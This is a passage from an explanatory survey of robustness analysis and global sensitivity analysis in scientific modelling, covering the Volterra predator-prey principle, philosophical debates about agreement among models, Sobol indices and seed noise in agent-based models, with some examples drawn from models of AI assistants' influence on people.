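The principle holds under the first three changes but fails in the last row, where prey decline. Crowding adds a term −cy² to the predators' equation, and the prey then settle at [γ + m + c(α − m)/β]/δ. This level rises with m only if c is smaller than β, that is, if predators harm each other less than they harm the prey. When crowding is severe, poisoning some predators reduces competition among the rest, so the survivors can live on fewer prey.

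However, a weaker version of the principle holds even there, because the number of prey per predator rises from 25 to nearly 29. Lehtinen states the principle in terms of absolute numbers, while *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) states it as a rise in the relative abundance of prey. Only the relative version holds in every row of this example, so whether the result is robust depends on its wording.

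In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) finally changed the modelling technique, from equations to a simulation of individual predators and prey. When they added a biocide, they found the Volterra principle again. Instead of β and δ, such a simulation needs rules for how each animal behaves and a representation of the space it lives in. These are false in different ways from Volterra's equations.

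Two criticisms weaken this result. Wybo Houkes and Krist Vaesen pointed out that when an agent-based version did not show the Volterra property, it was replaced with a more sophisticated one. If modellers keep adjusting a simulation until it gives the expected answer, its agreement with the older model is no surprise, and they have used the principle to test the simulation instead of using the simulation to test the principle. Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, argues that the various predator-prey models are cases of one general model. Proving a result once for a general model is useful, perhaps more useful than deriving it five times, but the models then no longer provide separate pieces of evidence.

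### What a robust theorem asserts

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's idea into a procedure, which Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, break into four steps:

1. Examine a group of models and find a result they share.
2. Find the mathematical structure that produces it in all of them.
3. Translate that structure into a claim about causes in the world.
4. Look for conditions under which the result fails.

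Robustness analysis produces a robust theorem, a conditional claim that if the common causal structure is present, then, other things equal, the result will follow. For the Volterra principle, the common structure is negative coupling, which means that more predators reduce the growth of prey and more prey increase the growth of predators. The theorem is that if two species are negatively coupled, then, other things equal, a general biocide will favour the prey.

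The qualifier "other things equal" matters a great deal here. The absolute version of the principle fails for the severely crowded predators in the last row of the table, even though they are still negatively coupled to their prey. The fourth step should uncover conditions like this, and a modeller who stopped after the third would have stated the theorem too broadly.

Even when a theorem is robust, somebody still has to show that the causal structure exists in the Adriatic, or in a human population, before concluding that the result occurs there. Weisberg thought a robust theorem has some support even if nobody has tested it directly, as long as there is evidence that its type of mathematics can adequately represent the type of system being studied. He called this evidence low-level confirmation.

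### Does one of the models have to be true?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published the best-known objection in 1993. They argued that when every model in a set implies a result, this proves the result only if researchers know that one of the models is true. Houkes and colleagues illustrate the point with a version of Schelling's model in which people look several squares away before deciding to move. Even if a pattern appears whatever the range of vision, a researcher may conclude that it exists in a real city only if there is reason to think that one of these models is right for that city. If house prices matter and every model leaves them out, the agreement does not support that conclusion.

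Orzack and Sober also suggested that models may agree because they share something that the world lacks. Levins's two models of population growth are an example.

Weisberg answers part of the objection by limiting a robust theorem to the conditional claim that if the models' common causal structure is present, it leads to the result. That claim can be true even if every model in the set is false. But he also made a stronger claim, that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a result and people observe that result in the world, the common causal structure is very likely there too.

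Houkes and Vaesen challenge this second claim by asking how the modeller chose the models. One way is to pick a family in advance, such as all models of weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface. Comparing its members may show which structure produces a certain movement, but it cannot show that surfaces lack friction, since every member assumes this. The conclusion is therefore only as credible as the family was at the start. The other way is to compare models without any restriction. The common structure may then be an accident of which models people happened to try, and ruling that out would require trying every conceivable model.

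This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from agreement among the AI models described earlier. All three that represent individuals use assimilative influence, so if they agree that AI pulls people's values in some direction, that is no evidence that people move towards an AI's position when it is far from their own.

### Models that share their falsehoods

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) raised two further objections, and Kuorikoski and colleagues replied to both in detail. The first is that robustness analysis never removes all the false assumptions. For example, Henry Horn's model of how one kind of tree replaces another in a forest assumed that a new tree immediately replaces a dead one. Horn checked that his result held without this assumption, but he left other false assumptions untested. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argued that any remaining false assumption may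 be producing the result, so the model cannot identify a cause.

Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that this standard would mean rejecting every model, since only reality contains no idealisations. Even a model of gravity that used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would fail. They agree that Horn's single test was not enough. In their view, confidence comes in degrees and grows as a community of modellers tests one doubtful assumption after another. Their stated aim is also more modest than Levins's slogan suggests. They use robustness analysis to show that a result does not depend on assumptions that modellers adopted only to make the mathematics manageable. This raises confidence that the result follows from the core, provided the core is at least reasonably realistic.

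Odenbaugh and Alexandrova offer a counterexample from economics, the revenue equivalence theorem, which implies that under certain conditions different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money on average. The theorem withstands many changes but fails if bidders' valuations are not independent of each other, and in real auctions they often are not. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept this but deny that the theorem is a counterexample. They argue that robustness analysis reveals the theorem's dependence on an assumption known to be false, so nobody following their method would trust the theorem.

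The second objection is that the models are not independent. The same people build them with the same mathematical tools, and may choose new assumptions because these preserve a result they like. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that only the false parts of the assumptions have to be independent. In models of why industries cluster, some economists assume that transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, while others assume that a share of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions include the truth that moving goods farther costs more. Their false parts differ, and are independent if there is no prior reason to expect them to push the result in the same direction. Modellers also have a motive to show that a rival's result is fragile, which works against the bias towards agreement.

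They concede that the worry about shared tools is justified "at least to some extent". If a whole field never questions a core assumption, robustness analysis will not expose it.

Their 2010 paper defined auxiliary assumptions as independent when learning that a result follows from the core and one of them should not change anyone's expectation that it follows from the core and another. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objected that it obviously should, because the models share the core, so deriving the result in one makes it more likely to follow in the other. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that the condition is not credible but denies that robustness needs it. Small gains in confidence remain possible without it, but high confidence would require testing every false assumption.

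### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, tried to do without independence. On his account, a new way of getting the same result is useful if it eliminates a rival explanation. His example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The cause might have been currents, evaporation or some sexual drive in the pollen. Inorganic particles jiggled too, which eliminated the sexual drive. Further experiments eliminated other rivals, and each made it more probable that water molecules were knocking the particles around, as Einstein proposed.

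For models, the hypothesis is that the core produces the result, and the rival is that some auxiliary assumption does. If modellers replace that assumption and get the same result, they eliminate the rival. This is close to what modellers think they are doing, and it explains why some tests are worth more than others. For example, rerunning an opinion model with the agents numbered in reverse is usually worth little, because the numbering is seldom a serious candidate for explaining the result.

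Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for experiments but denies that it extends to most uses of models. Molecules in water can cause particles to jiggle in a laboratory, but a fact about the real world, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, does not by itself cause a computer to print a number. The hypothesis that the climate responds that strongly can explain the output only if we add that both models are good enough to detect this, for reasons other than luck.

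Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails when the models contradict each other, for instance about how clouds form. She explains why with a murder inquiry. In Room A, at most one person witnessed the crime, so if two people name the same suspect, the detective cannot explain their agreement by supposing that both saw it. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and all of them have agreed to give the same answer, so a second statement adds nothing to the first. A modeller who thinks that at most one cloud scheme can be adequate is in Room A, and cannot accept the hypothesis that both models are adequate. A modeller who thinks the difference between the schemes is irrelevant is in Room B, and has no rival hypothesis to eliminate. A modeller who does not know which of these views is right is still in one of the two rooms, so Harris argues that the account fails in that case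 too.

The third case looks less secure than the other two. A modeller who is unsure whether the cloud scheme matters gives some probability to both models being adequate and some to the first scheme having produced the result. If the second model gives the same result, that rules out the first scheme as the source, much as the pollen's sexual drive was ruled out. But part of what the agreement makes more probable is that the cloud scheme is irrelevant, which is a fact about the models. Whether it also makes the climate prediction more probable depends on how far the modeller trusted the models in the first place.

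Harris accepts that agreement can be evidence in some cases. Suppose the detective knows that exactly one person in Room A is a witness. If everyone there independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect too. This is equivalent to Orzack and Sober's condition that the set of models is known to include a true one, and both sides agree that robustness is then evidence. Modellers of human opinion, however, have no guarantee that any of their models is true.

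Lehtinen objects to Schupbach's account for a different reason. Its formal version assumes that, if the hypothesis is right, the next model will almost certainly give the same result. But a modeller can be that certain only if the assumption they are about to change already seemed irrelevant, in which case they learn very little from the test.

### Learning from a tautology

Orzack and Sober returned to the subject in 2025 with Brian McLoone. As Lehtinen reports their argument, a derivation shows that if the core and certain auxiliary assumptions are true, the result follows. If the derivation is valid, that conditional is a tautology, true whatever the world is like. Standard probability theory gives every tautology a probability of 1, and learning something that already had a probability of 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Deriving the Volterra principle from any number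 of models therefore could not confirm it.

Lehtinen accepts this for logically omniscient reasoners, who know every consequence of their beliefs the moment they form them. Such people would never need to run a model. Actual modellers do not know what follows from their assumptions until they work it out, and McLoone and colleagues had themselves invited approaches outside the standard theory. Lehtinen offers two rules for how a modeller's expectations should change:

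- If a new combination of assumptions that includes X yields the result, the modeller should become more confident that X is needed for it.
- If a combination without X yields the result, the modeller should become less confident that X is needed, or drop the idea altogether.

Volterra's first derivation used the core and all three auxiliary assumptions, so by the first rule each of them gained some credit. Later modellers let prey hide and still derived the principle, so by the second rule the assumption that prey cannot hide loses its credit and the core gains some. Lehtinen adds that the test must show that the result doesn't depend on an assumption that might really have mattered. The second rule also denies credit to irrelevant assumptions. Somebody could add "the moon is made of green cheese" to Volterra's assumptions and derive the principle from the new combination, but the added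 assumption would gain no credit because the principle follows without it.

A simplified calculation shows how large the gains might be. Suppose a model has three auxiliary assumptions, and a modeller gives each an independent 30 per cent chance of being needed for the result. The chance that none is needed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Showing that one is not needed raises this to 49 per cent, and showing the same for a second raises it to 70 per cent. With twenty such assumptions, which an agent-based model can easily have, the chance starts at about 0.08 per cent, and ruling out one raises it only to about 0.11 per cent. Lehtinen claims only that confidence rises, and he grants that it may remain very low.

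His second rule partly fixes a weakness in the first. The core appears in every derivation because the modellers put it there, so its presence is poor evidence that the result needs it. A better test is to remove the core and see whether the result remains. Climate modellers do this with control runs, which leave out the rise in carbon dioxide and fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. Similarly, modellers of social influence could switch the influence off and see whether the population still divides.

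Even if both rules are sound, they concern only the link between assumptions and results, which Lehtinen calls non-empirical confirmation. In his account, evidence about the world also requires observations, which can support a model's untested results indirectly. Suppose that climate models yield both the warming of the past century and a prediction of future warming. Temperature records support the first result. If robustness analysis shows that both results depend on the same core, the records also lend some support to the prediction. This requires that at least one of the model's results has passed an empirical test, so a model of human values under AI that has matched no observation cannot gain support this way.

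### What the two sides share, and what a failure teaches

The disagreement is now narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Lehtinen accepts Orzack and Sober's point that robustness does not change how strongly direct evidence supports a result. Kuorikoski and colleagues write that a modelling exercise without new data cannot be empirical confirmation, and that whether to call the gain in confidence "confirmation" is "largely a terminological matter". Houkes and Vaesen, who are critical of robustness analysis, accept that it helps people explore and build models. Dethier (2024), in *The Unity of Robustness*, is an exception, arguing that agreement among models can confirm in the same way as agreement among experiments. Most of the others hold that a robust result deserves belief to the extent that independent evidence supports the core assumptions the models share, and that the auxiliary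 assumptions shown not to drive the result were the ones worth worrying about.

Both sides have a use for fragile results. Houkes and colleagues suggest that failures to reproduce a result may be the main benefit of changing the modelling technique. For example, AnneMarie Borg and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier finding about communication among scientists when they rebuilt the model around the exchange of arguments. They then looked for the assumptions that made the difference and learned which kinds of research the earlier finding might apply to. Some fragile theorems serve as baselines. The Hardy-Weinberg theorem in genetics holds only if there is no natural selection and no random drift, which is never quite true. Biologists use departures from it to decide where to look for those forces.

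A failure is also more conclusive than a success. If a correct change to one assumption removes a result, the result depends on that assumption, and no further models are needed to show it. If the result survives the change, it may still depend on any assumption that hasn't been tested. A failure can also point to something worth measuring. For the Volterra principle, this is whether predators harm one another more than they harm their prey. For Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, it is whether an AI trusts each user less as the number of users grows, which a developer could find out.

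## How do Sobol indices measure which inputs matter?

Robustness analysis can show that a result survives a change in one assumption, while global sensitivity analysis measures how much each assumption matters when many are uncertain at once. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which finds how widely a model's output varies when its inputs vary over their plausible ranges. Sensitivity analysis then divides that variation among the inputs. The most widely used measures for this are Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol published in 1993.

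### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers use a simpler method, varying one input at a time from a baseline. They move the input to each end of its range, record how the output changes, and reset the input before moving the next. This takes few runs, and it is clear which input caused each change.

The tracking lag in Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants shows what the method misses. The formula derived earlier is

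lag = (1 + α/λ)v/w

where α is the assistant's influence, λ its learning rate, w the person's rate of learning from the environment, and v the speed at which the environment moves. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the default lag of 0.08 by 0.16, and halving λ to 0.05 increases it by 0.04. Someone who had run only these two tests would expect a lag of 0.28 from making both changes together. The correct figure is 0.44, because a stronger pull does more harm when the assistant's picture of the person is older. Two inputs interact in this way whenever the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a method that never moves both cannot detect it.

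Tomašev and colleagues partly avoided the problem by mapping their simulation results over pairs of inputs, such as α and λ, or α and w. These maps can show an interaction between two inputs, but not one that appears only when three inputs change together.

One-at-a-time tests also leave most combinations of inputs untried. If every input is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube, and the tests all lie on three lines through its centre. The tests are therefore confined to the sphere that just touches the cube's faces, which fills about 52 per cent of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only about 0.25 per cent of the ten-dimensional cube. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) points out that even this figure greatly overstates the coverage, because the tests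 form a thin cross that occupies hardly any of the sphere. They also miss all 1,024 corners of the ten-dimensional cube, where every input is at an extreme.

Changing one input at a time is enough if a model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever values the inputs take. But Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one in ten. About a third of the papers nevertheless changed one input at a time, while 41 per cent used a global method. The reviewers suggest several reasons for this, including that models crash more often when many inputs change together, and that an analysis that doesn't understate the uncertainty may produce a range of outcomes too wide to be useful. But the crashes can help reveal mistakes in the model, and the reviewers say that it is unusual to run a global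 analysis without finding one.

### Dividing up the variance

In a global analysis, the modeller gives every input a probability distribution, such as an equal chance of any value between 0.05 and 0.5, and runs the model on many random combinations. The output Y then has a variance, Var(Y), which is its average squared distance from its mean.

Suppose somebody now discovers the true value of one input, Xᵢ. The output will usually vary less than before. How much less depends on what the value turns out to be, so we average over all the possibilities. With E for an average and a vertical bar for "given", the total variance splits into two parts:

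Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y|Xᵢ)]

The last term is the variance that remains, on average, once Xᵢ is known. The term before it is the part that has gone. To calculate it, find the average output at each value of Xᵢ and take the variance of those averages. Dividing this by the total gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that Xᵢ explains on its own. It can be 0 even for an input that matters. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the output Y is their product, then knowing only one of them leaves Y just as uncertain as before. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, even though the two inputs together determine Y.

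When the inputs are independent of one another, the interactions make up the rest of the variance. For three inputs,

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

where S₁₂ is the share that comes from the interaction of the first two inputs, and so on. A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 such terms, or 1,023 for ten inputs, which is too many to estimate. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli therefore proposed adding up all the terms that involve a given input. For the first of three inputs, the total-effect index is S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. Fortunately, nobody has to calculate the terms separately, because their sum equals

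STᵢ = E[Var(Y|all inputs but Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) explains an input's total-effect index as the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input exactly. In the product example, the index is 1 for both inputs. Total-effect indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

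A high first-order index means that an input is worth measuring more precisely. A total-effect index of 0 means that the modeller can fix the input anywhere in its range without changing the output. A low first-order index does not justify fixing an input. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) show this in *sensobol* with a step-by-step version of the growth equation from Levins's example, whose inputs were the growth rate r, the population K that the environment can support, and the starting population. The growth rate had a first-order index of only 0.03 but a total-effect index of 0.76, because its interaction with the starting population produced about 67 per cent of the variance. At lower growth rates, the population settles near K whatever its starting size. When r is above 2, the population keeps overshooting K and falling back, so its size at the end of the run can depend on its starting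 size.

### Estimating the indices from model runs

Few models are simple enough to solve on paper, so modellers usually estimate the indices with a sampling scheme developed by Saltelli. They draw two random tables, A and B, each with N rows of input values. For each input they then make a third kind of table, which copies A except for that input's column, taken from B. Here is a single row for the tracking lag, with Y = (1 + α/λ)/w. (The speed v multiplies every lag equally, so leaving it out does not affect any input's share.)

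| Source of the row | α | λ | w | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 12 |
| A with α from B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 |
| A with λ from B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 30 |
| A with w from B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 8 |

The first and third rows differ only in α, so the whole difference in output comes from α. Half the squared difference, (100 − 40)²/2 = 1,800, is a very rough estimate of the variance that involves α. The same calculation gives 50 for λ and 512 for w. Averaging each input's estimates over all N rows and dividing by Var(Y) gives its total-effect index.

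First-order indices need the opposite comparison. The second and third rows have only α in common, so if their outputs tend to be high together and low together over many rows, α must be the reason. Write Y_A and Y_B for the outputs from A and B, and Y_AB for the output from A with one column taken from B. The two estimates are then

STᵢ ≈ average of ½(Y_A − Y_AB)² / Var(Y)

Sᵢ ≈ average of Y_B(Y_AB − Y_A) / Var(Y)

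The scheme requires N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the k mixed tables, or N(k + 2) in total. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, applied it to a simulation of tumour growth with ten inputs and N = 512, requiring 6,144 combinations of inputs. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives a range of hundreds to thousands for N and describes the amount of computation as prohibitive for large agent-based models. Some methods can estimate first-order indices alone with a number of runs that does not grow with the number of inputs, but Saltelli's approach to total-effect indices needs N more runs for each added input.

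Estimates of Sobol indices contain sampling error, so Puy and colleagues recommend adding a dummy input that the model never uses and estimating its indices too. If a real input's indices are not clearly higher than the dummy's, its apparent influence may be noise.

Replacing the model with a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, can reduce the computing time. Ciampaglia (2011), in *A Bounded Confidence Approach to Understanding User Participation in Peer Production Systems*, used one for an opinion model of a community like Wikipedia. Users and pages each have a position between 0 and 1, which might represent a style of writing. They influence each other under bounded confidence, and users who seldom find pages within the confidence limit leave sooner. Ciampaglia ran the simulation ten times at each of 50 combinations of ten inputs, fitted an emulator to the average time that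 users stayed, and calculated the indices from the emulator.

Only two inputs had much effect. The confidence limit had a first-order index of 0.65 and a total-effect index of 0.73. The length of time a fully satisfied user would stay had indices of 0.18 and 0.23. Every other input, including the speed at which opinions changed and the rates at which users and pages arrived, had a total-effect index of 0.03 or less. Some first-order estimates were slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true index, so they give a rough idea of the error. The analysis ignored the first two simulated years, and Ciampaglia thought the speed of opinion change might matter more while a community was still forming.

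### The tracking lag by hand

The formula for the lag is simple enough that we can calculate its Sobol indices without sampling. In this example, α, λ and w are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.05 and 0.5. The ranges are illustrative, and neither they nor the indices come from Tomašev and colleagues.

For an input x that is uniform between a and b,

E[1/x] = ln(b/a)/(b − a)  and  E[1/x²] = 1/(ab)

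which here gives 5.117 and 40. The mean of α is 0.275, its variance is 0.45²/12 = 0.016875, and the mean of α² is 0.0925. Because the inputs are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[Y] = (1 + 0.275 × 5.117) × 5.117 = 12.32

E[Y²] = (1 + 2 × 0.275 × 5.117 + 0.0925 × 40) × 40 = 300.6

Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives a variance of 148.9.

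The first-order index of α is the variance of E[Y|α] divided by the variance of Y, which is 148.9. Averaging Y over λ and w gives E[Y|α] = (1 + 5.117α) × 5.117. Its variance is 5.117⁴ × 0.016875 = 11.57, so the first-order index is 11.57/148.9, or about 0.08. The total-effect index uses the variance of Y when λ and w are held fixed, which is 0.016875/(λ²w²). This averages 0.016875 × 40 × 40 = 27 over λ and w, so the total-effect index is 27/148.9, or about 0.18.

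The table gives the results for all three inputs. The last two columns show the results when w varies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other ranges stay the same.

| Input | First-order, wide range for w | Total-effect, wide range for w | First-order, narrow range for w | Total-effect, narrow range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, the assistant's influence | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| λ, the assistant's learning rate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
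| w, learning from the environment | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With the wide range, the first-order indices add up to 0.80, so interactions account for a fifth of the variance. About half of that comes from the interaction between λ and w, since a slow assistant matters most to someone who learns little from the environment.

Sobol indices are averages, so learning an input's value can increase the variance in a particular case. Learning the value of w removes 54 per cent of the variance on average, but if w turned out to be 0.05, the default in the original paper, the variance would rise from 149 to about 688. Y could then range from 22 to 220, depending on the assistant.

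### How the ranges decide the ranking

In the same model, w is by far the most important input with the wide range and by far the least important with the narrow one. This happens because a Sobol index reflects both an input's effect and how uncertain the modeller is about it. The index should fall as the range narrows, since someone who already knows w fairly well has little to gain from measuring it again. But a modeller can make almost any input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range, so it is misleading to read 0.54 or 0.04 as a fact about people alone.

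*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on three environmental models. The methods usually ranked the inputs similarly, but the choice of input ranges was critical. In a crop model, for example, some combinations of input values produced impossibly dense leaves, so the team worked with subject specialists to adjust the ranges, going back and forth between ranges and results.

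When an input has no agreed range, a modeller can try several and see whether the ranking changes. Newman and colleagues mention a proposed "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", which would do this systematically by collecting ranges from published work and repeating the whole analysis many times. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) uses a strict standard, counting an input as robustly the most important only if its lowest first-order index across all the distributions considered is higher than any other input's highest.

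No input in the table meets this standard. The first-order index of w falls as low as 0.04, and that of λ falls to 0.18, well below the 0.54 that w reaches. The standard can also be too strict. It does not place λ robustly above α, because the lowest index of λ (0.18) is less than the highest index of α (0.24). But those two figures come from analyses with different ranges for w. Comparing the inputs within each analysis shows that the first-order index of λ is always about 2.4 times that of α.

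### Does a small index make a conclusion fragile?

Tomašev and colleagues' main conclusion about the lag is that it increases with the assistant's influence, α. This holds for all positive values of the inputs, because raising α by a small amount raises Y by that amount divided by λw, which is always positive. With the wide ranges, α explains only 8 per cent of the variance on its own, which means that it contributes less than w to the uncertainty about how large the lag is. Neither the low index of α nor the high index of w weakens the conclusion, because no positive value of either input can reverse it.

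The Volterra principle provides a contrasting case. With the values used in the earlier table, and with predators that crowd one another to a degree c, a biocide that kills at rate m leaves a prey population of

Y = 50 + 100m + 1,000c(1 − m)

Suppose c and m are both uniform between 0 and 0.2. The expression averages 150 over c for every value of m, so the biocide's first-order index is exactly 0, and its total-effect index is about 0.004. Anyone screening inputs for importance would discard it. But the biocide increases the prey only when c is below 0.1, so the claim that it increases the prey is false for half the range of c.

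The influence of the assistant and the rate of the biocide therefore both have small indices, but one conclusion is completely robust within its model and the other is not. To test a conclusion, the modeller has to make it the output. In the predator-prey model, the output could be the change in the number of prey when the biocide is added. All of the variation in the sign of that change would then come from c.

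The choice of output can also change which inputs matter. The lag with an assistant is 1 + α/λ times the lag without one. If this ratio is the output, w has no effect, although it is the most important input when the output is the lag itself. With the same ranges for α and λ, their first-order indices become 0.26 and 0.61. Neither analysis can test the assumptions behind the formula, such as the environment moving in a constant direction.

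### Morris screening, Shapley effects and whole distributions

If a model has dozens of inputs or takes hours to run, the modeller may first want to eliminate the inputs that hardly matter. Max Morris's method, published in 1991, changes one input at a time from many different starting points. It moves every input once from each starting point, so a model with ten inputs needs 11 runs per starting point, one at the start and one after each move. Twenty starting points therefore require 220 runs, compared with the 6,144 in Rohr and Nardini's Sobol analysis. Each move gives an elementary effect, the change in output per unit change in input. The modeller ranks the inputs by the average size of these effects, ignoring sign. If an input's effects vary a lot, the input either interacts with others or has a curved relationship with the output, but the method does not distinguish between the two.

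Rohr and Nardini say that Morris's method ignores interactions, whereas Saltelli and colleagues classify it as global because it samples the whole input space. They differ partly in emphasis, since the method can indicate interactions but does not measure their share of the variance. *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022), a study of energy models, recommends Morris's method for ranking inputs and variance-based methods for measuring their absolute effect. It also includes a choice between two ways of building the model in its ranking, along with the numerical inputs.

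Morris's original version kept the signs, and comparing the two averages can show whether an input's effect changes direction. In the predator-prey example, the biocide's effects range from +100 to −100. They average 0 with the signs and 50 without them, so the direction of the effect depends on something else.

Shapley effects are for inputs that depend on one another. For example, developers who make more influential assistants might also update them faster, so high values of α would tend to occur with high values of λ. The variance then no longer splits in a unique way, and Sobol indices can't be read as shares of it, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains. Shapley effects use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If we learned the true values of the inputs one after another, each new value would explain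 some of the variance. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount it explains over every possible order.

Shapley effects always add up to 1. If the inputs are independent, each one receives its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is involved in. For the lag with the wide ranges, this gives 0.13 for α, 0.26 for λ and 0.61 for w. With dependent inputs, the division can be misleading because an input that the model never uses can have a positive effect. If it is an exact copy of an input that determines the output, each has a Shapley effect of 0.5. The effects then describe what we could learn about the output from knowing an input, which may differ from what would happen if we changed that input.

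All these measures except Morris's rely on variance, which Puy and colleagues warn may describe uncertainty poorly when outputs are very skewed or form several clusters. Opinion models easily produce clusters. Suppose tolerant populations always end with an average opinion of 0.5, while intolerant ones end at 0 in half of the runs and at 1 in the other half. The mean across runs is 0.5 in both cases, so the first-order index of tolerance is 0, even though tolerance determines whether the population goes to an extreme.

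Distribution-based measures, also called moment-independent measures, can detect this. They compare the distribution of outputs over all runs with the distribution when one input is fixed. Emanuele Borgonovo's version averages half the area between the two density curves over the input's possible values. It gives 0 if the input makes no difference, and 0.5 in the tolerance example.

Even a measure of this kind does not show which input values lead to which outcome. To find this out, Rohr and Nardini summarised each tumour simulation as a list of numbers, used a clustering algorithm to sort the simulations into four typical patterns, and looked up the inputs behind each pattern. This gave a ranking of the inputs similar to the one from Sobol indices, and also showed where in the input space each kind of tumour occurred.

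## What goes wrong when sensitivity analysis is applied to agent-based models?

Unlike the formulas in the last section, agent-based models seldom give the same output every time they run with the same inputs. They use random numbers to choose who meets whom, so identical inputs can lead to quite different societies. A single run may also take minutes or hours. Sobol indices still exist for such models, but they take a lot of computation to estimate and are easy to misread. Many modellers skip sensitivity analysis altogether. *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models* (Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of two journals in which 88 per cent of the papers from 2009 and 76 per cent of those from 2010 had no serious sensitivity analysis.

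### Noise from the random seed

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Two runs with the same inputs and different seeds can give different results, so the seed causes some of the output variance. Let V be the variance caused by the inputs, and σ² the average variance between repeated runs at the same setting. Averaging n runs at each setting reduces the seed's contribution to σ²/n but doesn't remove it, so the total variance is V + σ²/n.

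This distorts the two Sobol indices in opposite directions. First-order indices shrink, because the total variance they are divided by grows from V to V + σ²/n. Total-effect indices are inflated. Their estimate uses the squared difference between two runs that are meant to differ in one input only, but if each run has its own seed, the two runs differ in their seeds as well. An input that does nothing at all then gets a total-effect index of

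(σ²/n) / (V + σ²/n)

The table shows the size of both distortions when the seed causes as much variance between single runs as the inputs do.

| Runs averaged at each setting | First-order index of the only input that matters | Total-effect index of an input that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Without noise, the two columns would read 1 and 0.

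Noise of this kind may explain a puzzling result in Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*. In their simulation, 200 agents play simple two-person games, and each agent can also change which game it plays. They wanted to know when a population settles on games that are close to zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They varied five inputs over 3,584 settings, ran each setting three times, and analysed the results with Sobol indices and with PAWN, a distribution-based method that confines one input at a time to a narrow part of its range. For the zero-sumness of the games, the two methods gave very different pictures:

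| Input | PAWN index | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of payoffs | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Loss aversion | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Risk aversion | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Preference for partners with similar incomes | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Rationality | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

All five inputs have high total-effect indices, but four of them matter little according to PAWN. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the high indices to interactions among the inputs, and regard the two methods as supporting each other overall.

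But noise could have made up 0.49 of the variance even after they averaged three runs. Subtracting 0.49 from each total-effect index leaves 0.39, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0. These figures are close to the first-order indices and put the inputs in almost the same order as PAWN. That much noise would also explain why the first-order indices add up to only 0.48. PAWN would avoid the problem because the noise is present in both of the distributions it compares. Strong interactions could produce the same table, so noise is only a possible explanation. The dummy input that Puy and colleagues recommend would help to distinguish between the two. If its total-effect index were also near 0.49, the apparent interactions would be mostly noise.

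Repeating each setting more times reduces the noise but multiplies the computing time. With eight inputs and N = 1,000, Saltelli's sampling scheme needs 10,000 settings. Running each one 50 times means 500,000 runs, which would take a single processor almost a year at one minute per run.

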